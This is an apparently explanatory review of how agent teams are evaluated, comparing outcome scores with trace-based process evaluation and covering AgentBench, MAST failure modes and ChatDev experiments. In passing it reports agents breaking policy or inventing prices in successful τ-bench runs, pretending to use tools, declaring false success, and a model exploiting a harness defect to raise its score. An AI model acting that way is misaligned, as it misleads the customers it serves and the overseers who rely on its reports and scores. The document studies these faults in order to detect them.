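# Process and outcome evaluation of multi-agent AI systems: which coordination failures final scores miss

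## Agent teams, their traces and the benchmarks that score results

A multi-agent AI system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share files to do one task. Each agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. Outcome evaluation scores only the final answer, or the final state of the files and databases that the agents worked on. Process evaluation scores what happened during the run, such as which agent delegated what, which agents received which information, and whether any agent checked the work. Outcome scores are easy to compare and dominate published results. Some researchers argue that they miss coordination failures, which are faults in how agents divide, share, combine or check work, rather than in one agent's reasoning.

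### A team of four

Suppose a town council asks a team of four agents for a two-page report on what it would cost to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. A lead agent, or orchestrator, divides the task, delegates the parts and assembles the result. It starts a researcher, a writer and a checker. These are sub-agents, meaning agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. The checker is the team's verifier, an agent or program that accepts or rejects another agent's work. Delegation depth is the number of levels of sub-agents below the lead. It is one here, and would be two if the researcher started search agents of its own.

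Every model runs in a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it start sub-agents. Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that scores reported for a model actually measure the model and its harness together. For a team, the harness also determines settings such as which agents can message which others.

That arrangement and the order of the messages make up the coordination pattern. In a chain, the researcher hands notes to the writer, and the writer hands a draft to the checker. A fact lost at the first handover is missing for every later agent unless one of them looks it up again. In a star, such as the bus team, every message passes through the lead, which can compare what the sub-agents send but can also lose details when passing them on. In a full mesh, any agent can write to any other, so the writer can ask the researcher directly about a doubtful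 figure. The drawback is more traffic, since a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links in a full mesh but only n − 1 in a chain or a star. With four agents, that is six links compared with three, and with ten agents it is 45 compared with nine.

### What the trace contains

A trace is the full record of a run's messages, tool calls, file changes and results. For the bus report, it might look like this.

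| Step | Agent | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | A message to the researcher: find bus prices, running costs and grants |
| 2 | Researcher | Nine searches, the pages they returned, and a notes file, which mentions that the national grant has closed to new applicants |
| 3 | Researcher | A summary for the lead, with the size of the grant but not its closure |
| 4 | Lead | A message to the writer with the summary, without the notes file |
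| 5 | Writer | A draft that subtracts the grant from the total cost |
| 6 | Checker | A comparison of the draft with the summary, then an approval |
| 7 | Lead | The finished report |

The report is wrong because the council cannot get the grant. An outcome-level evaluator looks only at the last row. The evaluator may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model used to score an answer or a trace. An evaluator working from a list of facts that a good report must contain will mark this report down if the list covers the grant's status, and may well pass it if not.

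A process-level evaluator reads all seven rows. The researcher found the closure but left it out of the summary, which the lead then forwarded without the notes. The checker compared the draft with the same faulty summary and approved it. This is a false acceptance, a verifier's approval of wrong work. Failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step that caused a failed run, is debatable even in this toy case. The researcher omitted the fact, but the error would not have occurred if the lead had forwarded the notes or the checker had opened them.

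In practice evaluators often mix the two approaches. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent checks both that the refund has gone through and that the agent called the tool for verifying the customer's identity. An evaluator who looked only at the refund would miss a skipped identity check. For research agents, Anthropic suggests testing coverage (whether the answer contains the key facts), the quality of the sources, and groundedness (whether the retrieved sources support the claims). An evaluator can test coverage on the finished bus report, but testing groundedness also requires the pages that the researcher retrieved, which are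 in the trace.

### AgentBench, a model of outcome scoring

AgentBench is one of the best-known outcome benchmarks for agents. The first version, *AgentBench* (2023), came out in August and covered 27 language models; the conference version by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) covers 29. Its test set has 1,014 problems in eight environments. For each environment, the table gives the scoring rule, the average score of the original models, and the score of gpt-4, the strongest model in the study.

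| Environment | The agent's task | What the score measures | Average | gpt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answer questions or change files through a Linux command line | Share of problems solved | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Database | Query or modify a MySQL database | Share of problems solved | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answer questions from Freebase, a large store of linked facts | F1, a measure of overlap with the correct set of answers | 13.9 | 58.8 |
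| Digital card game | Beat a programmed opponent with four fish cards | 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate | 12.0 | 74.5 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Find the story behind a riddle through yes-or-no questions | Share of the story's key points reached | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| House-holding | Find, clean and move objects in a text simulation of a home | Share of tasks completed | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | Buy a product that fits a description | Match with the requested attributes, options and price | 30.7 | 61.1 |
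| Web browsing | Carry out a task on web pages | Share of steps that match a reference action | 11.6 | 29.0 |

The database environment illustrates outcome scoring. When the task is to change a table, the grading program computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the table the agent leaves behind and compares it with the hash of the correctly modified table. Any series of commands that produces the right table counts as a success. The puzzles, by contrast, give partial credit for progress.

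Web browsing is the exception. Even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks, so Liu and colleagues scored individual steps instead. A step succeeds only if the agent picks the same page element, and performs the same operation on it, as the human annotator who recorded the reference. An agent gets no credit for taking another workable route, a weakness that checking the end state would avoid.

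To combine the eight results, Liu and colleagues divide each score by the average for that environment and take the mean of the eight ratios:

overall score = (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + s₈/a₈) / 8

For gpt-4, the ratios range from 2.0 in web shopping to 6.2 in the card game, with a mean of 4.01. The division keeps web shopping, where many models earn points fairly easily, from dominating the mean. It also ties the scale to the models of 2023, whose average is 1 by construction, and makes a percentage point in the puzzles count almost nine times as much as one in web shopping.

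The main finding at the time was a wide gap between commercial and open models. Claude-3 opus ranked second to gpt-4 with a score of 3.11, while the best open model, codellama-34b, scored 0.96. The study included no open model larger than 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues judged that even gpt-4 was not yet a practically usable agent.

### How the runs ended

In a first step towards process analysis, Liu and colleagues sorted AgentBench runs by how they ended: normal completion, a conversation too long for the model, a reply in the wrong format, an action the environment did not allow, or a task limit, which an agent reaches by using up its rounds or by repeating itself. The endings varied greatly between environments. Format errors ended 53.3% of the database runs, invalid actions ended 64.1% of the household runs, and 82.5% of the puzzle runs hit the task limit. In more than 90%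 of all runs that hit the limit, at least two of the last ten replies were nearly identical, so most of these agents were repeating themselves.

These labels are useful but coarse. In the operating system tasks, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most runs that ended normally had failed, and the label doesn't show why. In the household tasks, the two figures are almost equal (13.1% and 13.0%), presumably because a run continues until the agent succeeds or runs out of chances. Assigning finer categories, such as those in MAST, a taxonomy of failures in agent teams, requires somebody to read the trace.

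Liu and colleagues did read some traces, and they print two attempts at the same household task, putting a clean bar of soap on a countertop. The agent built on gpt-3.5-turbo repeatedly opened and closed the same cabinet. The gpt-4 agent searched the cabinets, sinks and toilet, found nothing, and declared that the task had failed. This was not a valid action, so the simulator returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent went on, found the soap on the countertop, cleaned it and put it back. Liu and colleagues present the run as a success and credit gpt-4 with self-reflection. That is fair, but the success rate, which counts the run like any other success, does not show that the agent had also given up too early and would have failed in an environment that accepted its declaration.

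### Where AgentBench stands now

A later version of the benchmark, AgentBench-FC, has agents act through function calls, which are structured requests to named tools. It keeps five of the eight environments (operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping). *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group at Tsinghua University, reports a plain average over these five, so its scores cannot be compared with gpt-4's 4.01. GPT-5 averaged 52.2% and Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, 58.2%. An open model with 32 billion parameters rose from 37.2% to 70.4% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on the same five kinds of task.

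That last result calls for some caution about high scores, because the benchmark seems to measure, in part, practice with its particular environments. On a separate test of function calling, the same training raised the model's overall score only from 59.9% to 61.4%. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model on web shopping alone, it solved none of the household tasks. The models in this comparison are also more than a year old, so we can infer little about current ones from the ranking.

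Researchers still use AgentBench, though more as a testbed than to compare the newest systems. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the widely used suites, and *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses several of its environments in training experiments. Steel.dev's *AgentBench* page, a vendor leaderboard last updated in April 2026, mainly covers the function-calling version and warns that aggregate scores hide large differences between environments.

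### From single agents to teams

AgentBench tests single agents. In each run, one model takes turns with one environment. The card game adds an opponent and the puzzles add a host, played by gpt-3.5-turbo, but neither is a teammate. The software can run many agents at once, but only as separate tests in parallel. Delegation and handovers fall outside the benchmark's purpose, so leaving them out is not a fault. The complaint is about using scores of this type to judge teams.

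Agent teams are often scored on benchmarks designed for single agents. The blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reviews nine benchmarks from the literature on agent teams and counts seven that were designed for single agents. The other two, TravelPlanner and Silo-Bench, test coordination directly. HumanEval, one of the seven, consists of 164 small programming problems. MetaGPT, a multi-agent system, scores 85.9% on it, but that score doesn't show how many tokens (the units of text that models process) the team used, how many of its turns were redundant, or what happened when one agent got stuck.

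A better-known case is Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent directs several sub-agents. According to Gu, it outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. Much of this advantage may come from using more computation rather than from good teamwork, since the number of tokens used alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance in Anthropic's analysis of a related web-search benchmark. The 90.2% figure does not separate the two explanations.

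Gu argues that AgentBench and similar benchmarks are insufficient for larger systems, and that evaluators should report process measures alongside the outcome. *AI Agent Systems* makes a similar proposal and lists eighteen measures, including success rate, cost, error recovery rate and loop rate.

These proposals rest on two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a final score does not show why a team failed. Hardly anyone disputes this, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* documentation recommends traces for this reason, as a source of more data on why an agent succeeds or fails. The stronger claim is that a good score can conceal a coordination failure, because a team can pass even though its trace contains a fault in how the agents divided, shared, combined or checked the work. The bus report would be such a case if the evaluator's list of facts left out the grant,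 or if the writer had happened to look up the grant and correct the total, making the report right despite the failed handover. An invented example can show only that this is possible. Evidence from real teams is needed to show whether it happens often and whether the concealed faults do any harm.

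## The argument: what a final score can and cannot show

A grading program reduces everything an agent team did to one score, often just pass or fail. Many different runs get the same score, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone what happened in a run. The case for also reading traces depends on what the score leaves out and whether a process evaluator can recover it without introducing other kinds of errors.

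### How a fault stays hidden

The report on electric buses may pass even if there was a fault in the teamwork, because another agent repaired it, as when the writer happens to look up the grant. A defender of outcome scores can answer that teams are supposed to catch their members' mistakes, and that counting every repaired mistake as a failure will penalize the teams with the best safeguards. This is a good answer if the repair is dependable. If the writer looks up grants in only one run out of ten, the team has a problem that a single pass doesn't show.

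The lead may also have ignored the researcher's notes and done all the work itself, in which case delegating only raised the bill. But working alone may well be the best plan for a two-page report, and a token count is enough to detect the waste.

Sometimes a team gets a good score by luck. The researcher overstates the price of a bus, the writer undercounts the fleet, and the total falls within the grader's tolerance. More runs help in this case, because errors seldom cancel out twice, so a team that relies on luck will have a poor average score.

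More runs don't help when the check doesn't cover the fault, for example because the list of facts omits the grant. Evaluators can address this by lengthening the list, without examining a trace. But some faults don't show in the report at all. If the researcher pasted a supplier's confidential prices into a public web form, an evaluator could learn of it only from the trace or the website.

A change in a score can be as ambiguous as the score itself. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a score rose because the model had become able to work around a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once an engineer fixed the defect.

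Different runs can deserve the same score. AgentBench's database grader is right to disregard the commands that produced the correct table, because a user who wants the table has no reason to prefer one series of commands to another. The argument for process evaluation therefore needs the further premise that runs with equal scores differ in something the user has reason to care about.

### Two teams that both score 80%

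A team's final score on one set of tasks does not show how it will perform on others. Consider two imaginary teams, each made up of a worker that answers questions and a verifier that checks the answers. In team A, the worker is right 80% of the time and the verifier approves everything, so the team scores 80%. In team B, the worker is right only 60% of the time, but the verifier catches half of the errors and the team corrects them. The corrections add 20 percentage points, so team B also scores 80%.

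If p is the worker's accuracy and c is the share of its errors that the team catches and corrects, then

score = p + (1 − p) × c

A final score alone cannot determine both the worker's accuracy and the share of its errors that the verifier catches. A score of 80% fits a worker at 80% with no working verifier, a worker at 70% with a verifier that catches a third of the errors, a worker at 50% with a verifier that catches 60% of them, and many combinations in between. The scores of these systems diverge when the worker's accuracy changes.

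| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| False acceptance (share of wrong answers that the verifier approves) | 100% | 50% |
| Score | 80% | 80% |
| Score if the worker's accuracy falls by 20 points | 60% | 70% |
| Score if the worker's accuracy rises by 10 points | 90% | 85% |

Team A's score changes by a full point for every point of change in worker accuracy, and team B's by half a point. B is therefore the better choice for a user who expects harder questions, and A for one who is about to install a better worker model. The teams also need different repairs. A verifier as good as B's would raise team A's score to 90%, an easy improvement that can't be identified from the score of 80% alone.

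The example simplifies real teams by assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that every correction succeeds, and that the verifier catches the same share of errors on harder questions. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the verifier may also fail on questions the worker gets wrong, especially if both run on the same model. If team B's verifier caught only a third of the errors on the harder questions, B would score 60% and lose its advantage over A.

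An evaluator could also tell the teams apart without reading traces, by scoring both on a harder set of questions. The example is therefore a stronger argument against relying on one score from one set of tasks than against outcome scoring in general. With traces, though, the evaluator can spot the difference earlier, from existing runs, if someone can tell which of the worker's answers were wrong.

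### How many runs it takes

Another argument for process evaluation is statistical. To tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, an evaluator needs roughly this many independent runs of each system:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 75% one takes about 1,090 runs per system. By the same formula, distinguishing a 90% false acceptance rate from a 50% one takes about 17 wrong worker answers per system. The formula is rough for such small samples, and a standard correction raises the 17 to about 22.

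Comparing 1,090 with 17 overstates the advantage of process evaluation. The first figure is the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 5 points, while the second is the number of wrong answers needed to detect a difference of 40 points. If the worker is right 80% of the time, the team needs about 85 runs to produce 17 wrong answers. A fairer comparison is how many runs each method needs to detect the same change in the verifier, from 90% to 50% false acceptance. The table assumes, as before, that the team corrects every error it catches.

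| Worker's accuracy | Team's score before and after | Runs per system, using scores | Runs per system, using the verifier's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% and 80% | 120 | 43 |
| 80% | 82% and 90% | 290 | 85 |
| 95% | 95.5% and 97.5% | 1,320 | 340 |

Process evaluation still has the advantage, but by a factor of three or four rather than 64. Either method can easily detect large improvements. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The formula gives a similar number, about 20 runs to distinguish 40% success from 80%. The statistical argument matters more for mature systems, where the remaining differences are small.

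Doctors have had the same dispute over hospitals. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician at the University of Michigan, divided the evidence on quality of care into structure, process and outcome. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* lists him among the supporters of process measures and calls the choice between process and outcome a major unsettled issue. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) imagined two hospitals treating heart attacks. One uses none of the proven treatments and loses 30% of its patients, and the other uses them 31% as often as it could and loses 25%. Detecting the difference from death rates would take three years and 1,350 patients per hospital, while detecting it from treatment records would take 27 patients. The advantage of measuring process is much larger here than in the verifier example because a treatment saves only some of the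 patients who get it, whereas every error the verifier catches becomes a correct answer. Mant and Hicks add that monitoring a process is inappropriate without evidence that it improves outcomes, which randomised trials had supplied for heart attacks. Mant's later review, *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), notes that outcomes also reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as a surgeon's skill. It recommends outcome indicators where differences in care are likely to change outcomes appreciably and the outcome is common enough to detect the change.

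### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

Language-model researchers studied this question in mathematics before agent teams were common. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared different ways of training a model on grade-school problems. A model trained on full written solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% wrong. Human annotators also checked the solutions with correct final answers, where the gap was wider. They found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's solutions and 19.8% of the second's.

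These estimates are noisy. The first ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% and the second from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators had to find a mistake or only one. Some of the mistakes are harmless. In one published example, the model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer.

Another result from Uesato and colleagues supports outcome-based evaluation. They trained a reward model, which scores solutions, using only labels for the final answer. Its predictions for individual steps matched human labels of those steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. With enough information about outcomes, the model had apparently learned to recognise sound steps. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where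 a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They used reward models to pick the best of many solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had different training data, the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled experiment, and training on steps again did better. They think final-answer labels do worse partly because these labels give credit to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, though they concede that their problem set may exaggerate this.

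Both studies are about training, and their models are long out of date, but newer models also reach right answers by faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. Such errors are hard to establish, and the researchers had to make the final judgment themselves in 16 of the 24 cases.

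In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model, came from what they regard as invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. They exclude valid methods that merely differ from the reference solution, but one of their main examples is debatable. The task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. The method is wrong only if the examiner wanted a demonstration of number theory rather than just the primes.

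The automatic judges behind such counts also make mistakes. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert confirmed only 7 of the 15 errors that a judge had flagged in correct answers. Agents' actions are also harder to judge than most steps in mathematics. A search that finds nothing, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible precaution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that researchers have to estimate this from how the run turns out.

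### Risky conduct behind correct results

Critics of outcome scoring for agents tend to ask whether the agent followed an approved procedure. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation for critical uses such as medicine, finance and law must include the process. An agent can reach a correct answer after skipping a required step, pretending to use a tool, visiting an untrustworthy website or recalling a fact from memory that it should have looked up. They worry that such a success creates false confidence, and that a failure is hard to trace to its source when nobody has examined the steps.

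One proposed method gives each task a compliance checklist of yes-or-no questions, which an LLM judge answers from the full trace. In a small trial, a planner agent gave instructions to an assistant agent on 15 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on five new tasks. Two of the models had similar accuracy on the GAIA tasks but behaved very differently. o3-mini answered 40.0% correctly with a weighted compliance score of 44.3, and GPT-4.1-mini answered 33.3% correctly with a score of 70.2.

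One of the new tasks is to find how many points the drivers older than 28 scored in a certain Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 found the correct total, 46, but added up five drivers' points without running code, which reduced its compliance score to 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. Gritta and colleagues reply that running code was mandatory, whether or not it should have been. That justifies scoring consistently but not the rule itself, since adding five small numbers without code carries little risk. The checklist questions for this task also cover searching, reading and calculating, but not whether the planner and the assistant divided the work well. The trial shows that process and outcome can diverge in a two-agent system, but it does not show a coordination failure behind a correct answer.

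A larger study of single agents suggests how common such conduct might be. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model, involved at least one violation, such as an action against company policy or an invented price. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks by the ordinary score, 68% to 61%, but fell behind, 16% to 27%, when only successes without violations counted. A language model identified the violations, but the researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% or more of them for each model.

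A fuller outcome check would reveal many of these violations. In the airline tasks, misstatements of policy or data made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 55% for Mistral and 65% for Kimi. A customer who is told a false refund rule has received a bad result even if the database is correct, and an evaluator could catch this by grading the messages to the customer as part of the outcome. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying, however minor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes these "corrupt" successes from false success, in which an agent reports a wrong result as done. An ordinary check of the end state exposes false success.

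### Several routes can be valid

The main objection to process evaluation is that most tasks have more than one good solution. Anthropic therefore advises evaluators to grade end states rather than fixed sequences of tool calls in most cases, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Even a loosely written rule can penalise a better method. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline policy to get the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, and the test counted this as a failure. An airline might agree with the designers, so the evaluator has to decide whose interests a rule protects before deciding what a breach of it means.

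A process rule that makes sense for a team can also exaggerate the team's advantage over a single agent. The benchmark *TeamBench* (2026) gives the planner, the executor and the verifier separate permissions. Under its default grading, full teams passed 35.4% of the tasks, and a single agent with all the same information passed 15.9%. *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyses these runs, traces most of the gap to a required sign-off that single agents often did not write. When a missing sign-off no longer counted as a failure, teams passed 36.0% and single agents 31.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

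Gritta and colleagues call it "a tricky balancing act" to write precise questions that still allow flexible paths. They suggest looking more closely when accuracy and compliance differ, since the gap may come from a shortcut, a bad question or a new and legitimate solution. This seems a better use of a checklist than adding its score to the final result.

Uesato and colleagues suggested that training should use outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and the process elsewhere. This rule of thumb works for evaluation too. If a team edits a disposable copy of a database and the user wants only the correct table, comparing the final table with the correct one fully measures success, and a clumsy handover does no harm beyond the extra time and compute it uses. But for the bus report, no list of facts covers everything that could mislead the council, so it helps to know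 whether the checker opened the researcher's notes.

The hardest cases are skipped steps that do no harm in the run at hand but would do harm in another. The refund agent that skips the identity check, for example, issues correct refunds as long as every caller is genuine. If one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, a test with 200 ordinary calls has only an 18% chance of including one, but the missing check is visible in the trace of every call. An evaluator who thinks of impostors can add some to the test and catch the fault by its outcome, so reading the trace is most valuable for dangers that nobody thought to include.

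## What annotators found in the traces of agent teams

Most of the evidence on coordination failures in real teams comes from people who read traces and sorted the faults into types. The best-known result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They wanted to find out why agent teams often do little better than single agents on popular benchmarks.

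### Building the taxonomy

Six experts read 150 traces. They had no fixed list of faults and developed the categories as they read, a method that social scientists call grounded theory. To test whether different people would apply the categories in the same way, annotators labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and moved on to another five. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

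κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because many of the faults are absent from many traces, so even careless annotators would often agree. If chance alone produced 75% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the annotators agreed on 97% of the labels. This high agreement was among people who had worked out the definitions together. An engineer reading the definitions for the first time may well agree with them less often.

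Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the definitions. Its labels matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.77. They used the model to build MAST-Data, which contains 1,642 labelled traces from seven systems. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system. These rates can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differed. For example, ChatDev and MetaGPT write software, and AG2 mostly solves mathematics problems.

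### The fourteen failure modes

MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The shares in the table come from the final version of the paper.

| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
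| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of earlier messages | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when it should ask | 6.8% |
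| | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a teammate's message | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something a teammate needs | 0.85% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the work, or only part of it | 8.2% |
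| | Premature termination | The team stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |

The three categories account for about 44%, 32% and 24% of the failures. One run can contain several failure modes, and the shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of failures, not of runs.

Many later publications repeat the figures from an earlier version of the paper, which put the categories at about 42%, 37% and 21%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives them to two decimal places, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, also includes them. The old figures overstate the share of misalignment between agents by about five percentage points.

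In one published example of withheld information, a supervisor agent works with a phone agent that has to log in to an app. The phone agent has the username format the app requires but does not share it with the supervisor, and the supervisor never asks why the login keeps failing. The task fails after several exchanges. A final score would correctly record the failure, but an engineer who saw only the score could easily blame the app or the password.

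The main example of poor verification is a chess program written by ChatDev. The team's review falsely accepted the program, which had errors when it ran. The review covered superficial matters such as whether the code compiled, and no agent checked the program against the rules of chess. A final score would expose the errors if the grader played a few games, but not if it only compiled the code.

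### How many of the failures involve two agents

Reasoning-action mismatch, the most common failure mode in the "inter-agent misalignment" category, requires only one agent, despite the category's name. For example, if the researcher on the bus report concludes that it needs the price of a charging station and then searches for timetables, it has contradicted its own reasoning.

Reasoning-action mismatch is evidently common even where there is no team to coordinate. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), who include some of MAST's creators, applied the taxonomy to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses outages in cloud software. The mismatch occurred in 92% of the failed runs with Kimi-K2 and 94% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 31% with Gemini-3-Flash.

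Without this mode, the misalignment category shrinks from 32% of all failures to about 19%. Also removing task derailment, which can happen to an agent working alone, reduces it to just under 12%. But checking one another's work is part of teamwork too, so a reader could reasonably add the verification failures to the 19%, for a total of about 43%. That would be an upper estimate, since an agent can also check its own work badly. The data therefore support quite different estimates of how often coordination is at fault. The high agreement between annotators does not help to choose among them, because people can apply labels consistently whether or not the category's name fits its contents.

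A second reading of the traces points towards the lower end. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, wanted to turn misalignment failures into test questions about what one agent should have understood about another. They started with 423 traces labelled as misalignment and excluded 258 from AG2, in which an assistant solved mathematics problems with a partner that only executed code and so had no knowledge or intentions for the assistant to misjudge. They based the exclusion on a sample of eight of these traces, all of which fitted this description.

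Ishfaq and Melo then reviewed 242 misalignment traces from other systems and found only 39 in which an agent had clearly failed to consider a teammate's role, knowledge or intentions. In one of them, a coder agent wrote a clock time in a field that accepts only whole hours, and the tester checked the schedule but not the format. Even this could be an ordinary programming error that the tester missed. But 39 is a low estimate, because each trace also had to yield a clear question with a clear answer, and a genuine misunderstanding may not. Ishfaq and Melo also did not look for other coordination faults, such as duplicated work.

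The frequencies also depend on the model, and MAST-Data comes from older ones such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 and CodeLlama. In the outage runs, Sebin and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of cases and Kimi-K2 in 7%, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. The definitions will probably remain useful for longer than the percentages, though perhaps not for every kind of team. MAST's systems share an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, so separately owned agents may fail in ways that MAST does not list.

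### Two changes to ChatDev

A fault that annotators label in a failed run may not have caused the failure, because the run might have failed without it. Cemri and colleagues therefore changed how a team worked and measured whether it succeeded more often.

The researchers tested two changes to ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The original system succeeded 25.0% of the time on 32 programming tasks. Success rose to 34.4% when the researchers rewrote the role instructions so that agents kept to their place in the hierarchy. Separately, they turned the one-way workflow into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with all the review comments, or when it reached a round limit. That version succeeded 40.6% of the time.

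The underlying model stayed the same, so any difference in success would have to come from how the team was organised. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cause than any count of labels. It also fits Cemri and colleagues' argument that many failures stem from the system's design rather than the model's limits.

The experiment is very small, however. The three percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32. Even if the review loop broke none of the programs that the original team had got right, chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as five gains and no losses, in either direction, about one time in 16. On the same assumption, chance would produce a split as lopsided as the three extra successes under the new role instructions one time in four. If either change also broke some programs, the evidence is weaker still.

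Even if a larger experiment confirmed the gain, it would show that more checking helped, but not that the checking had to come from a team. The review loop gives the agents more attempts at the same program, and a single agent allowed to revise its work as often might improve too. Under the better arrangement, 19 of the 32 tasks still failed, and Cemri and colleagues conclude that the failures they identified call for more sophisticated solutions.

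### 3,211 failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer taxonomy that focuses on what agents say to one another. It is based on debates among teams, mostly of three, five or seven agents, built on open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In the standard arrangement, every agent first answers the same question independently. The agents then see one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and may revise their own. The debate lasts at most five rounds and ends early if the agents agree. If they don't agree, a moderator picks an answer. Some teams had a supervisor or specialised roles instead, and others wrote code.

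The researchers ran 7,300 tasks, covering programming and questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, and 3,543 runs ended with a wrong answer. They kept the 3,211 failed runs that lasted more than one round and used small language models to summarise each run, describe its faults and sort them into six categories. A run can belong to several categories.

| Category | Failed runs | Share | Most common fault in the category |
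|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 3,046 | 94.9% | Agents keep a wrong framing after a correction (1,993 runs) |
| Consensus and decision | 2,677 | 83.4% | Agents agree before anyone has verified the answer (1,913) |
| Coordination and orchestration | 1,702 | 53.0% | A moderator or supervisor chooses badly or leaves a conflict unresolved (1,379) |
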